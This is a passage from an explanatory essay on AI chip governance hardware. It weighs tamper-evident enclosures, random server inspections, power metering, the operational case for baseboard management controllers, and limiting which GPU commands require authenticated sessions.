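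A tamper-evident enclosure could protect the most important connections. It would have to cover the GPU baseboard, the HMC, the GPUs' voltage regulators and the wiring between them. The BMC could stay outside and supply only power and messages. Repairs would cost more, because a technician who opened the enclosure would need someone the regulator trusted to check and reseal it. Cooling pipes and power cables would also need openings that the owner could not use to get inside.

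Inspectors can open a random sample of servers rather than every one. If the owner has altered 5 percent of the servers, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered server. If the owner has altered only 1 percent, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The owner must not know in advance which servers will be chosen, and the inspectors must check the wiring as well as the firmware, or they could miss a device like Hudson's.

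Between visits, separate electricity meters can catch crudely falsified power readings. A regulator would still need signed records from the GPUs, or probes close to them, to check what the electricity was used for.

### The case for keeping powerful BMCs

Operators have good reasons not to remove features from their BMCs. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI servers, and each needs one restart a month that only a BMC can perform remotely. Without BMCs, technicians would have to restart about 330 servers a day by hand. At half an hour per visit, that would take more than 160 hours of work a day, and each training run that depended on one of those servers might have to wait.

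The need is growing as AI machines become denser. AMD's Helios rack has 72 GPUs spread over 18 compute trays, plus six switch trays, and a fault in one tray can interrupt work on the others. A cooling failure also requires a quick response, even if the host has crashed. NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle all had speakers on an October 2026 conference panel whose description calls manageability a "critical factor" in building larger AI systems. Microsoft's *Maia 200*, about the company's own AI chip, presents monitoring and managing chips and racks as a way to keep its service running.

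The strongest candidates for removal from the controller are features that few operators of large fleets use every day, such as IPMI, virtual discs and the graphical console. Automated systems can install operating systems over the network instead of from a virtual disc. Removing these features gives an intruder fewer ways to take over the host and steal a model. But even the smallest useful controller must be able to cut the power when a GPU overheats, so it can also stop a chip that is working properly.

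Operators can get part of the benefit without designing new hardware. For some servers built to another company's design, Google sends the management traffic through its own security processor. The original BMC still manages the server, but Google does not rely on the BMC's login or encryption. This is probably the most practical improvement for companies that already own thousands of ordinary servers.

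For chip governance, the choice of BMC matters less than which commands the GPU accepts. A powerful BMC can restart a server, run its fans and lower its power limit without being able to raise a link cap, renew a license or approve firmware. The companies on the October panel are considering a common USB connection for managing AI hardware, and Caliptra 2.2 adds USB support. If the companies agree on a standard, it could also specify which commands a GPU accepts only through an authenticated SPDM session.
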